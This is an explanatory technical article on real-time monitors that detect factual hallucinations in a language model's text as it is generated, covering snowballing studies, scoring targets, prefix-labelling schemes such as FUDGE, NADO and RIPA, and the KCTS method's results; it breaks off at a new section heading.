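# Monitors that check a language model's text for factual errors while it is being written

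## How a language model writes and where a monitor steps in

A hallucination monitor is a function that scores a language model's text for factual errors while the model is still writing. The monitored model is called the generator. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The software around the generator picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation. A 300-token answer takes 300 of these rounds, and a monitor can step in at any of them.

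### One token at a time

At each round the generator gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a raw score $z_v$, known as a logit. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading tokens and a high one spreads it out.

Suppose the text so far is "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in". Assume each year is a single token and only three are possible at temperature $T = 1$: 1932 at 50%, 1930 at 30% and 1923 at 20%. (These probabilities are invented; the correct year is 1932.) Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it writes 1932. Random sampling at $T = 1$ writes a wrong year half the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, which raises 1932 to about 66%. Top-k sampling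 keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. With $k = 2$ and $T = 1$, it drops 1923 and raises 1930 to 37.5%. None of these settings adds knowledge, so if 1930 were the most probable year, greedy decoding would write it every time.

Suppose the draw comes out as 1930. Ordinary decoding does not erase tokens, so every later probability depends on a text in which the bridge opened in 1930. If the generator also learned from its training data that construction began in 1923, a fluent continuation is "seven years after work began", which fits the wrong date but is false. Once that is written, the prefix (the text so far of an unfinished answer) contains two errors caused by one wrong draw.

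### Two senses of hallucination

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for two different failures. The first is a statement that is false about the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), three popular models each answered a question about the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. The second is a statement that a supplied document does not support. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summary that begins "Former goalkeeper", where the generator's most likely next token was "Jeremy" but the source document supported "Nicky". *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) gives the usual terms, which are "factuality" for agreement with the world and "faithfulness" for agreement with the source.

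A claim can be true even if the source document doesn't support it, as when a summary of a company's annual report adds the correct founding year but the report never mentions it. A claim can also be supported but false, as when the report misprints a revenue figure and the summary copies it. A monitor that compares the text with the document will flag the year and pass the figure, and one that checks facts about the world should do the reverse. So anyone choosing a monitor has to decide which kind of error matters before comparing scores.

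### Snowballing

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave the name "hallucination snowballing" to the idea that one error leads to others. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. The first token of ChatGPT's and GPT-4's answers was "Yes" or "No" over 95% of the time. These questions take more steps than a model can do in computing one token, so the first word was often wrong. GPT-4 got 16.6% of the questions right and ChatGPT 39.9%.

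The models then wrote explanations to support their wrong answers. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 × 745, whose product is 9685. When the researchers showed these supporting claims to the same model in a new session, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT rejected 67%. The first token explains those errors, rather than missing knowledge. Raising the temperature hardly helped. Prompting the models to reason step by step removed many of the wrong answers, but in about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still failed, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim.

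This result is old for the field, and newer models have replaced both of those tested. The questions were also of a kind likely to provoke the effect. Later work finds snowballing in some settings and almost none in others.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that an early error leads to more errors later. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies, falsified a detail in the first sentence, such as a birth date, and let the model continue. The share of correct facts fell from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence, but rose slightly across all the text after the first sentence. Longer biographies did contain a larger share of errors. The researchers attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts it has learned well, because accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points when they let it split the same number of words between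 two topics.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, reports a stronger effect that grows with model size. In long answers from the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one. At 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. Larger models made fewer first errors, so these chains of errors started less often. Part of the effect may arise because neighbouring claims tend to share a subject, and a model that is weak on the subject will get both wrong. Chakrabarti restricted the comparison to answers that mix true and false claims. This excludes topics the model gets entirely wrong, but the remaining answers can still contain whole paragraphs on subjects it is weak on.

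Experiments that plant the errors avoid that problem. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a table of words and numbers and had them keep a running total over many turns. They then varied the share of wrong totals in the conversation history. As that share rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even though only the latest addition was scored. This happened even in models with over 200 billion parameters, but not in Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which write out reasoning before each answer. *PHRBench* (2026) placed either a true or a false statement beside science and coding questions. The false statements lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average across 18 models, and models rarely corrected them explicitly and reached the right answer. Those errors came from the prompt, however, not from the model's own writing. *HalluHard* (2026)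 tested multi-turn conversations on research questions and found that 10 of Claude Opus 4.5's 256 wrong references from the first turn came back later, as did 34 of GPT-5.2's 166.

These findings are easier to reconcile if the size of the effect depends on how much the later text relies on the early claim. A birth date that is off by a year affects almost nothing else in a biography, but when an answer opens with "No", that word constrains the whole explanation. Early rejection by a monitor probably helps most in answers that state a conclusion first and then argue for it.

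When a monitor repairs an error automatically, fewer errors later in the text are no evidence that the repair is true. Sadi and colleagues took 111 answers in which a wrong fact had led to further claims, replaced the wrong fact with the right one, and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, but it fell about as much when they substituted a different wrong fact. The models almost never knew these facts (they got 2 of 111 right when asked the question alone), so Zhang and colleagues' explanation, that an early token suppresses a truth the model knows, cannot apply here. Some of the drop may come from writing the continuation again, since Sadi and colleagues had picked answers that already contained follow-on claims.

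### The monitoring loop

Every monitor in this field runs some version of the same loop.

1. The generator writes some tokens. The batch may be a single token, a fixed number of tokens or a whole sentence.
2. The monitor scores the new tokens, given the prompt and the prefix.
3. The system compares the score with a threshold. A score on the risky side is a flag. (Some monitors score trustworthiness instead of risk, and then a *low* score raises the flag.)
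4. The system acts. It accepts text that passes. It rejects text that fails, and then it can replace the tokens with others, rewrite the passage to keep only the sound part, or stop.

If the answer is still going, the loop returns to step 1 with a longer prefix.

The designs differ mostly in the size of the batch and in the last step. *Monitoring Decoding*, by Chang, Cao and Lin (2025), scores a few tokens at a time against a larger language model and searches for replacements when they fail. *LettucePrevent* (2026) runs the whole loop before each token is chosen, so it never has to withdraw one. It scores the most probable candidates for the next token against the source document and lowers the logits of those it classifies as unsupported. The generator then samples a token. Harary and colleagues also check candidates before one is chosen, and in their example the penalty on "Jeremy" leads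 the generator to choose "Nicky" instead.

In *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*, Li, Channing and colleagues (2026) check longer segments, reject any that the detector flags, and sample again until one passes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) use a system that stops and declines to answer when the risk is high.

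### Checking at the end, or choosing among several answers

An alternative is to check the text after the generator finishes. The checker can then see every sentence in full and has time to search the web, but it is slow. SAFE, a pipeline that splits an answer into single facts and runs Google searches on each, took nearly 29 minutes and cost about 49 cents per answer when Zhao and colleagues measured it without parallel processing. Their own checker took 7 minutes and agreed with human annotators on 89% of facts, compared with 84% for SAFE. Holding the answer back until the check is done can keep a false claim from the reader, but the generator can still build on that claim as it writes, which may leave much of the answer to correct.

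Errors can also become harder to spot as the text around them grows. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied pipelines in which each language-model agent works on the previous one's output. GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21 points over four stages, as the agents turned raw figures into narrative. Running the same checking tools between stages instead of only at the end cut the share of surviving hallucinations by 42 points, and the first checkpoint alone caught three quarters of them. This is fairly direct evidence for checking early, but the first checkpoint had bare numbers to match against reference values, which a monitor reading half a sentence of prose does not have.

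Another alternative is to draw several complete answers and choose one, often the one that agrees best with the rest. This works on errors the generator makes only some of the time. With five independent draws on a question that has one right and one wrong answer, a majority vote is wrong about 16% of the time if each draw is wrong 30% of the time, but 99.9% of the time if each draw is wrong 95% of the time. Chang and colleagues give an example of the second situation, in which a wrong "24" has such a high probability that it appears in sample after sample, so agreement among the samples favours the error. Replacing that one token with "It" was enough to correct the answer. Real draws also resemble one another more than independent ones would, which weakens the vote further.

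A monitor can catch the "24" before the generator writes anything that depends on it, provided that the monitor's score does more than repeat the generator's confidence. Unlike the other two methods, a monitor has to judge unfinished text, and a wrong flag changes an answer that was going well. Resampling also cannot find a fact that the generator never learned. On questions like the 111 that Sadi and colleagues used, a monitor without an outside source can usually do no better than stop the answer.

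### Counting a monitor's errors

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 names, dates and figures in a set of answers, and 100 of them are hallucinations. These counts are invented:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The 90 flags on correct items are false positives, and the 20 hallucinations the monitor missed are false negatives. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that fall on hallucinations, 80 of 170, or 47%. The false positive rate is the share of correct items that the monitor flags, 90 of 900, or 10%. Many papers combine precision and recall into F1, which is $2PR/(P+R)$ and comes to 0.59 here. Accuracy is a poor guide because this monitor is right on 890 of 1,000 items, while one that never flagged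 anything would be right on 900.

Obeso and colleagues label their training data with a pipeline that searches the web. They tested this pipeline on text in which they had inserted errors. It found 729 of the 904 errors, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the items they had left unchanged. Its precision depends on both of these rates and on how many correct items there are for each false one.

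All of these figures depend on the threshold, but AUC does not, because it measures only how the monitor ranks items. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct item. If three hallucinations score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two correct items score 0.5 and 0.2, the hallucination scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues' best monitor reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a method that measures how much the meaning varies across repeated samples. An AUC of 0.90 does not determine how many correct tokens a monitor would reject, since that depends on where its operator sets the threshold.

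## Judging unfinished text: when to check and what the score should predict

Most prefixes are neither true nor false. For example, "The Sydney Harbour Bridge" makes no claim. "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened" is a true claim, and adding "in" gives a monitor nothing more to check. A monitor that runs after every token still has to score each of these prefixes, so its designer has to decide what the score should be when there is nothing to judge yet.

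### What a prefix leaves open

Language models often write a number or name as several tokens. Suppose the generator writes 1932 as "19", "3" and "2". The prefix "opened in 193" can still become the right year or a wrong one, such as 1930, but a classifier that treats it as a finished sentence may flag it for giving the year as 193. "The bridge is 1" is also wrong if read as a complete length in metres, but the true length, 1,149, starts with the same digit. Other errors are certain before the number is complete. No year that starts with "192" can be 1932, so a monitor could reject that date one digit before the end.

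Later words can also change whether a sentence is true. "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" is false, but adding "according to a popular myth" makes it true. A monitor that checks at "Moon" has to judge the sentence before those words appear. "It is a myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon" is easier to judge because "myth" comes first, but this only helps a monitor that reads the whole prefix. A monitor that checks only the newest clause will flag this true sentence. It will also pass "It is a myth that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932", which is false because the bridge did open that year.

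Almost every prefix has both true and false continuations. For formal rules, such as the grammar of a programming language, there is a standard way to handle this. *ChopChop* (2025) calls a prefix $\omega$ "completable" under a rule $\Phi$ if at least one continuation $\omega'$ satisfies the rule:

$$\text{completable}(\omega, \Phi) = \exists\, \omega'.\ \Phi(\omega\omega')$$

A decoder can keep only prefixes that could still be completed as valid text. An open bracket passes this test because a later token can close it. The test is nearly useless for facts, because even a false claim such as "opened in 1930" can be followed by "according to one mistaken guidebook", which can make the whole sentence true. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring a prefix by its best possible completion, which would be just as lenient if the score measured truth. In *FUDGE*,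 Yang and Klein (2021) call a rule "prefix-checkable" if a generator can obey it by never choosing a word that immediately breaks it. Truth is not prefix-checkable in the way that poetic metre is, so a monitor has to estimate how likely the accurate and inaccurate continuations are.

### Three things a score can mean

Papers use "risk" for at least three quantities:

- A **present-error score** is the probability that the prefix already contains an error.
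- A **forecast score** is the probability that the finished text will contain one.
- An **item score** is the probability that the newest token belongs to a wrong name, date or other item.

They can disagree on the same token. Take the invented probabilities from the previous section (50% for 1932, 30% for 1930 and 20% for 1923). Suppose the year is the only thing it can get wrong, and this time it writes 1930. An ideal scorer would aim at these values:

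| | opened | in | 19 | 3 | 0 | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Forecast | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 1 | 1 |
| Item | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The forecast drops to 0.375 at "193" because 1923 is no longer possible, which leaves 1930 with 30 of the remaining 80 points. The item row can only be filled in with hindsight, because nobody can know while the text is being written that "19" will end up in a wrong date. The best available estimate at that token is 0.5.

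A present-error score is the easiest to act on, but it gives no warning. A forecast gives plenty of warning, but some of it is useless because there is no token to reject yet, as at the word "in", where the forecast is 0.5. Forecasts are also uninformative for long answers. If each claim is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, 64% of answers with 20 claims contain an error, and so do 99% of answers with 100 claims. The forecast for such an answer is high before the first word, so a forecast needs to cover only a short span, such as the rest of the current sentence. An item score returns to zero after the date, so the system can use it to find which tokens to replace.

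A forecast also depends on which model writes the rest, so the same prefix should get a lower risk score if a better generator will finish it. Nikulkov (2026) points out in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that this kind of score measures the expected outcome after continuation, not the quality of the prefix.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested how much this choice matters in mathematical reasoning. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, they trained models to score each step of a solution. To make forecast labels, they had a language model finish each partial solution eight times and recorded how often it reached the right answer. To make present-error labels for the same 860,000 solutions, they had another language model judge whether each step was correct. The scorer trained on forecasts was worse at finding the first wrong step,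 with an average F1 of 40.1 compared with 46.5 for the one trained on present-error labels. A scorer trained on 264,000 human labels from a different dataset reached 56.5. The order reversed when the scorers had to pick the best of eight finished answers, but the gaps were tiny: 65.9% for forecast labels, 65.3% for the model's present-error labels and 64.9% for human labels. A simple majority vote did better than all three.

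The forecast labels are noisy because a model can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a correct one. This noise matters more for deciding which token to reject than for ranking whole answers. A monitor that rejects tokens should therefore be tested on whether it locates the error, even if its scores rank finished answers well.

Error rates change with the definition too. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.5 label long reasoning texts, counting each sentence as a step. In text from Llama-3.1-8B, 39% of steps introduced an error, 59% of prefixes were in a "hallucinated state" (an earlier error still affected the reasoning), and 73% of final answers were wrong. Precision depends on how common errors are, so a monitor's precision on one of these targets is a poor guide to its precision on another.

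### How often to check

A monitor can run after every token, after a fixed block of tokens, after each named entity or number, or after each sentence. Waiting gives it more of the claim to read, but the generator keeps building on any error in the meantime. Consider this sentence, cut into 16 tokens:

The | Sydney | Harbour | Bridge | opened | in | 19 | 3 | 0 | , | seven | years | after | work | began | .

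The wrong year is complete at token 9.

| Check after | First check with the full year | Tokens written since | What the monitor can read by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | Token 9 | 0 | The date, but not what follows it |
| Every 4 tokens | Token 12 | 3 | The date and "seven years", but not what they count from |
| Every entity or number | Token 10 | 1 | The date, certainly complete |
| Every sentence | Token 16 | 7 | Both claims in full |

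Checking after every token gives the shortest delay, but the monitor most often has to judge text that is too incomplete to assess easily. In the example sentence, it runs eight checks before the date is complete, and each could produce a false positive.

Fixed blocks take little compute and are easy to build, but their boundaries don't depend on the text's meaning. The second block here ends at "193". If errors are equally likely to end anywhere in a block of $n$ tokens, the monitor waits an average of $(n-1)/2$ tokens after an error ends before checking it, which is 1.5 tokens for a block of 4 and 15.5 for a block of 32.

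Checking entity by entity is a sensible compromise for names, dates and figures, and Obeso and colleagues' monitor works this way. The system often needs one more token to determine whether an entity has ended, since "1930" could still become "1930s". It will also miss errors that involve no entity, such as the "not" in "The bridge did not open" when the bridge did open.

A sentence is the smallest unit that usually contains a whole claim, so many systems that reject and resample text work sentence by sentence. But in the example, a check at the end of the sentence comes after the generator has written "seven years after work began" to fit the wrong date.

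When to check also depends on where in an error the signal appears. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied answers from Llama-2 and Mistral models in which annotators had marked the hallucinated passages. They measured how spread out the generator's probabilities were at each token. This gave an AUC of nearly 0.8 on the first token of a hallucinated passage, but only slightly above 0.5 on later tokens. The typical passage was six to eight tokens long. A generator may spread its probability over several names, then assign high probability to the rest of a name once it has begun one. A monitor that uses this signal and checks at the end of an entity should therefore take the highest score within the entity, not just the last token's score. The first-token signal also varied a lot between answers, so it isn't dependable on its own.

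The best moment to check may depend on the signal as well as on the text. Lu, Pan and colleagues' monitor reads the generator's internal activations and gives the last token of each sentence about 2.7 times the weight of the first. They argue that later tokens hold a fuller summary of the sentence. This method beat an unweighted average over the whole prefix by 2.9 to 5.8 AUC points, partly because averaging over a long prefix gives the newest sentence little weight.

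Their results also show a monitor catching a smaller share of errors early in a text than later on. At a fixed threshold on Llama-3.1-8B, recall was 31–34% in the first third of the reasoning and over 80% in the last third, while precision stayed near 75%. Yet the monitor separated errors from correct steps better early on, with an AUC of about 0.89 compared with 0.82 later. The low early recall was therefore at least partly due to a threshold that suited the later steps, where errors were more common.

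### Training on finished text and running on prefixes

The easiest way to build a monitor is to take a classifier that judges complete answers and run it on each prefix, but this tends to work badly. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, measured how much performance suffers on a related task, stopping harmful answers before they are complete. They trained several classifiers on whole answers, then ran them after every token. Each system stopped an answer once it had flagged $k$ tokens, with $k$ between 1 and 10 chosen on separate data.

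The classifier built on Qwen2.5-7B did worse on incomplete answers, which were unlike anything in the training data. Its average F1 over harmful and harmless answers fell from 92.75 to 78.60, while the smaller classifiers lost between 3 and 10 points. The 7B classifier caught more of the harmful answers (recall rose from 92% to 98%), but it wrongly stopped 37% of harmless ones, compared with 7% when it read them in full.

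Their own system, the Streaming Content Monitor, learns from unfinished text. It has one output that scores each token and another that judges the whole answer from its last token. Training minimises

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{tok}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{hol}} + \beta L_{\text{logic}}$$

where $L_{\text{tok}}$ and $L_{\text{hol}}$ penalise wrong verdicts on tokens and on whole answers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The last term links the two outputs:

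$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\, c_{\text{tok}})$$

Here $c_{\text{hol}}$ is the harm score for the whole answer and $c_{\text{tok}}$ is the highest score of any token in it. The penalty encodes the rule that a harmful answer must contain at least one harmful token. If the whole answer scores 0.9, the penalty is 1.66 when the highest token score is 0.1 and 0.09 when it is 0.9. After training, the system drops the whole-answer output and runs the token scorer alongside the generator, one token behind.

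The 7B version reached an F1 of 97.45 and wrongly stopped only 2.3% of harmless answers. It also checks every token, so frequent checking alone can't explain the 37%. The system still scored 96.13 without the logic term, so most of the gain came from training with token labels. These labels were crude, because a language model marked the harmful sentences and the researchers then labelled every noun, verb and adjective in them as harmful.

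On average, the harm monitor needed only the first 18% of an answer's tokens. We shouldn't expect a hallucination monitor to work with anywhere near so few. The harm monitor also receives the prompt, and nearly all the harmful answers in the dataset were responses to harmful requests. Guessing "harmful" whenever the request was harmful would be right on about 79% of the dataset before the generator had written anything. A question about a bridge gives no similar sign that the answer will get a date wrong.

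Waiting for several flags also transfers poorly to factual errors. As $k$, the number of flagged tokens required, rose from 1 to 10, precision on harmful answers rose from about 84% to 98% and recall fell from 99% to 91%. That trade-off is good when a third of the words in a harmful answer are labeled harmful. But a wrong year may be only one to three tokens long, so a rule that waits for five flagged tokens would miss it unless the monitor went on to flag other text.

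Nikulkov found the same mismatch in reward models, which score how good an answer is and usually learn from pairs in which one answer is preferred. Standard reward models picked the better of two finished answers 84–94% of the time. When they were given only the first half of each answer, their accuracy fell to 48–60%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is because standard training uses only the score at the last token, so nothing controls the scores before it. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained this way may give arbitrary scores to partial text.

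To fix this, Nikulkov adds two penalties during training. One pulls the score at each prefix towards the final score, and the other discourages jumps between neighbouring tokens. For a model built on Qwen3-32B, accuracy halfway through an answer rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, with no loss on finished answers. The smallest models gained less. In one example, an answer listed the Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 in place of 8. The retrained model's score dropped sharply at the 10 and partly recovered as the later numbers came out right. A score that predicts overall quality should recover in this way, whereas one that tracks whether the text already contains an error would have stayed at its worst value.

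Researchers tried similar remedies on smaller problems before large language models were common. *Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders* (2020) tested three: training on truncated sentences, delaying each decision until more words had arrived, and having GPT-2 generate a possible ending for the classifier to read. *Towards Incremental Transformers* (2021) also found that delay and training on truncated sentences helped. Generated endings are risky for fact-checking because the model may write 1932 in the trial ending and 1930 in the real answer. A monitor could estimate the forecast score by generating many endings, but it would have to do so for every check.

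### Three ways to label one sentence

Training on prefixes requires a label for each prefix. Suppose a source document gives 1932, and a training example reads "The bridge opened in 1930 after years of work". Treat the year as one token. Three schemes label it as follows:

| Scheme | The | bridge | opened | in | 1930 | after | years | of | work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE (random cut after "opened") | – | – | bad | – | – | – | – | – | – |
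| NADO (whole answer's label everywhere) | bad | bad | bad | bad | bad | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| RIPA (switch at the first hallucinated token) | good | good | good | good | bad | bad | bad | bad | bad |

FUDGE, short for Future Discriminators for Generation, is Yang and Klein's method for steering text towards an attribute $a$, such as formality. It multiplies the generator's probability for each candidate token by a classifier's estimate that the finished text will have the attribute:

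$$P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, a) \propto P(a \mid x_{1:i})\, P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

The classifier predicts how the finished text will be labeled, so each training prefix gets the finished text's label. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) explains the method and notes that ordinary classifiers can't make this prediction. Yang and Klein describe training FUDGE's classifier on every prefix of each example. Later researchers often describe cutting each example at a random point instead, and the table uses that version.

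NADO comes from Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*. It puts the finished answer's label on every token. Calling "The bridge opened" bad looks like a mistake, since that prefix is true. But if the training answers are ordinary samples from the generator, the labels average out correctly. Of 100 sampled answers that begin "The bridge opened in", about 50 will go on to the right year and 50 to a wrong one. A classifier that fits these labels as well as possible will learn a score of 0.5, which is the true forecast. Meng and colleagues then reweight each token by how much it improves the chance of success:

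$$q^*(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) = \frac{R(x, y_{\le i})}{R(x, y_{\le i-1})}\; p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $p$ is the generator's probability, $q^*$ is the adjusted one, and $R$ is the probability that the finished answer will be good. In the bridge example, $R$ is 0.5 before the year is written. It rises to 1 after "1932", so the adjustment doubles the probability of that year from 0.5 to 1. The probability of "1930" becomes 0 because $R$ falls to 0 after it.

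Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023) describe Reward Inflection Point Approximation (RIPA) in *KCTS*. They object that cutting text at random wastes data and can label a prefix bad even when the cut has removed the hallucinated part, and that NADO's labels associate harmless early tokens with hallucination. RIPA labels text good until the first hallucinated token and bad from there on.

Choi and colleagues present these labels as an approximation of the forecast, but they fit the present-error score better. "The bridge opened in" is labeled "good" even if the generator would write the wrong year next half the time. After the error the two scores agree, because a text that contains an error will still contain it when finished. RIPA also labels the true phrase "after years of work" bad, so its score shows where the first error is but not which later tokens need replacing. The label stays bad even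 if the text later corrects itself.

### KCTS: the three schemes compared

KCTS stands for Knowledge-Constrained Tree Search. Choi and colleagues wanted to make a language model keep to a supplied piece of text without retraining it, so the errors here are unsupported statements. They define $f(y, k)$ as the probability that a finished text $y$ is grounded in the knowledge $k$. For a prefix they want the groundedness of the text it will become, which they call future groundedness:

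$$f(y_{<t}, k) \approx f(y, k), \qquad y \sim P(y \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The second part means that the generator, given the prompt $x$ and the prefix $y_{<t}$, writes the rest of $y$.

#### Training data

Labels that switch from good to bad at the first hallucinated token are expensive to collect by hand, so Choi and colleagues made theirs automatically in two ways. They paired a genuine response with an unrelated piece of knowledge and labelled every token bad. They also cut a response at a random point, had a language model finish it at a temperature above 1 to encourage hallucination, and labelled only the new ending bad. They trained the dialogue classifier on 20,000 original examples, 10,000 mismatched ones and 8,832 with a new ending.

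These labels are rough. An automatic evaluator's groundedness score fell only from 0.95 for the original dialogue responses to 0.63 for those with new endings, so many of the endings may have been at least partly supported. Even an ending that went wrong may have started with several correct tokens, in which case the label switched too early. The synthetic data also removes NADO's main justification, because NADO's labels average out to the true forecast only for ordinary samples from the generator, not for deliberately damaged text.

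#### Decoding

The simpler of the two decoding methods is Knowledge Weighted Decoding, or KWD. It reweights the 50 most probable tokens as FUDGE does, but with the RIPA classifier. KCTS adds a search that looks several tokens ahead. For each token it writes, it runs 50 simulations of four steps:

1. **Select.** Start from the current text and move down the tree of possible continuations, at each point taking the candidate $i$ with the highest value of $\bar{f}_i + c\,P_i \sqrt{N}/(1+n_i)$. Here $\bar{f}_i$ is the candidate's average groundedness so far, $P_i$ is its probability under the generator, $n_i$ is the number of simulations that have visited it, $N$ is the number that have visited its parent, and $c$ is 3.
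2. **Expand.** At the end of the path, add the generator's 50 most probable next tokens.
3. **Evaluate.** Score the partial text with the RIPA classifier. Standard tree search can write the text out to its end here, which is slow.
4. **Update.** Pass the score back up the path and adjust the averages.

The system then writes the token with the most visits. Suppose that after 16 simulations, "1932" ($P = 0.5$) has ten visits and an average of 0.9, "1930" ($P = 0.3$) has four visits and an average of 0.2, and "1923" ($P = 0.2$) has two visits and an average of 0.2. Their selection values are 1.45, 0.92 and 1.00. The next simulation goes to "1932", and "1923" ranks above "1930" because it has fewer visits.

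This takes 50 runs each of the generator and the classifier for every token. KWD takes one run of the generator and 50 of the classifier, and NADO takes one of each.

#### Results

The main test used Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which each reply should draw on a given passage. The generator was Flan-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters. The scores below come from UniEval, an automatic evaluator, on a scale of 0 to 100:

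| Method | Training labels | Groundedness | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | None | 75.70 | 71.69 |
| FUDGE | Whole answer, random cut | 83.53 | 73.68 |
| NADO | Whole answer, every token | 81.10 | 74.14 |
| Tree search | Whole answer, random cut | 83.90 | 74.54 |
| KWD | Switch at first hallucinated token | 87.86 | 70.27 |
| KCTS | Switch at first hallucinated token | 91.78 | 62.32 |

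The comparison between KWD and FUDGE is the most useful because they share a decoding method and differ in the labels. RIPA's labels added 4.3 points. Tree search added 3.9 points on top of RIPA but only 0.4 with the random-cut labels, so the search helped little until the scores on partial text improved. The comparison with NADO is harder to interpret because its classifier also has a different design, with a separate output for every token in the vocabulary. Choi and colleagues attribute part of its low accuracy to this design.

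On news summaries, consistency with the article was 90.6 for FUDGE, 93.7 for NADO and 96.6 for KWD. KWD, which uses RIPA's labels, again scored highest of the three, but this time NADO beat FUDGE. KCTS, which adds search, scored 96.0, so the search did not improve consistency on this task.

The fall in naturalness is harder to interpret because human ratings didn't match those from the evaluator, UniEval. UniEval scored KCTS 9 points below ordinary sampling, which could mean that strong steering makes text awkward. But when three people rated 100 replies for fluency from 1 to 3, they gave KCTS 2.92, FUDGE 2.82 and ordinary sampling 2.64. They gave ChatGPT a perfect 3.00, while UniEval gave it only 57.62 for naturalness. UniEval may give lower scores to longer, more informative replies. The raters also preferred KCTS to FUDGE on groundedness, by 2.37 to 2.19, and the gap was slightly larger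 among replies that didn't copy the passage. However, two of the three raters had co-written the paper.

KCTS still failed in some cases. In one conversation about fish protein powder, the passage covered only the powder's processing, purity and use as a food ingredient, but KCTS's reply said the powder was a good source of protein and tasted good.

#### Constraining only the first tokens

Choi and colleagues also ran KCTS on only the first few tokens of each reply and let the generator finish alone. Groundedness was 85.87 with 5 constrained tokens, 86.41 with 10, 89.99 with 16 and 91.78 with all 32, the maximum reply length. Constraining just the first five tokens gave about 63% of the total gain over ordinary sampling.

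This supports checking early, and it suggests a compromise in which the compute-heavy search runs only at the start. The finding may not carry over to long answers. In a reply of one or two sentences, whether the reply uses the passage at all depends largely on the opening words. But a biography makes new, unrelated claims in every paragraph, so five good tokens at the beginning can't do much to make the tenth paragraph accurate.

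### Work since KCTS

The KCTS results date from 2023 and come from a small model, and researchers have since revised most of the method's parts. The closest successors, *LettucePrevent* and the system by Harary and colleagues, also check candidate tokens against a source.

The main disagreement over labels is how to treat the steps after the first error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), on step-by-step reasoning, defines its labels by the position of the first wrong step, because whether later steps are correct "may become ambiguous". Zhang, Zheng and colleagues delete the later steps from some of their training data for a similar reason. RIPA keeps them and labels them all bad. Lu, Pan and colleagues allow the label to return to "good" once the reasoning has corrected itself. In their examples, the risk score for the prefix rose quickly after an error but fell only after several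 correct steps. Because of this lag, a monitor that stops or rewrites text could reject a correction the generator has just made.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report in *DiNADO*, a successor to NADO, that the original trains poorly when the desired outcome is rare. Error-free answers can be rare when answers are long, so whole-answer labels become less useful as answers get longer.

Two papers on models that describe images raise doubts about steering every token. To test whether anti-hallucination methods also improve the text that comes afterwards, *CONCOR* (2026) took prefixes written with each of four methods and let the unmodified model finish them. The continuations contained slightly more hallucinations than those that followed ordinary prefixes, and in the worst case the rate rose from 21.3% to 23.3%. Choi and colleagues found the opposite, but their method uses a classifier that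 compares the text with a reference passage, while these four adjust the model's probabilities by contrasting them with those of a deliberately weakened version. *HALMES* (2026) argues that intervening at every step can damage text that was already correct, so its system checks short segments for signs of a coming hallucination and changes the decoding only when it finds them.

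## Scoring with a larger reference model

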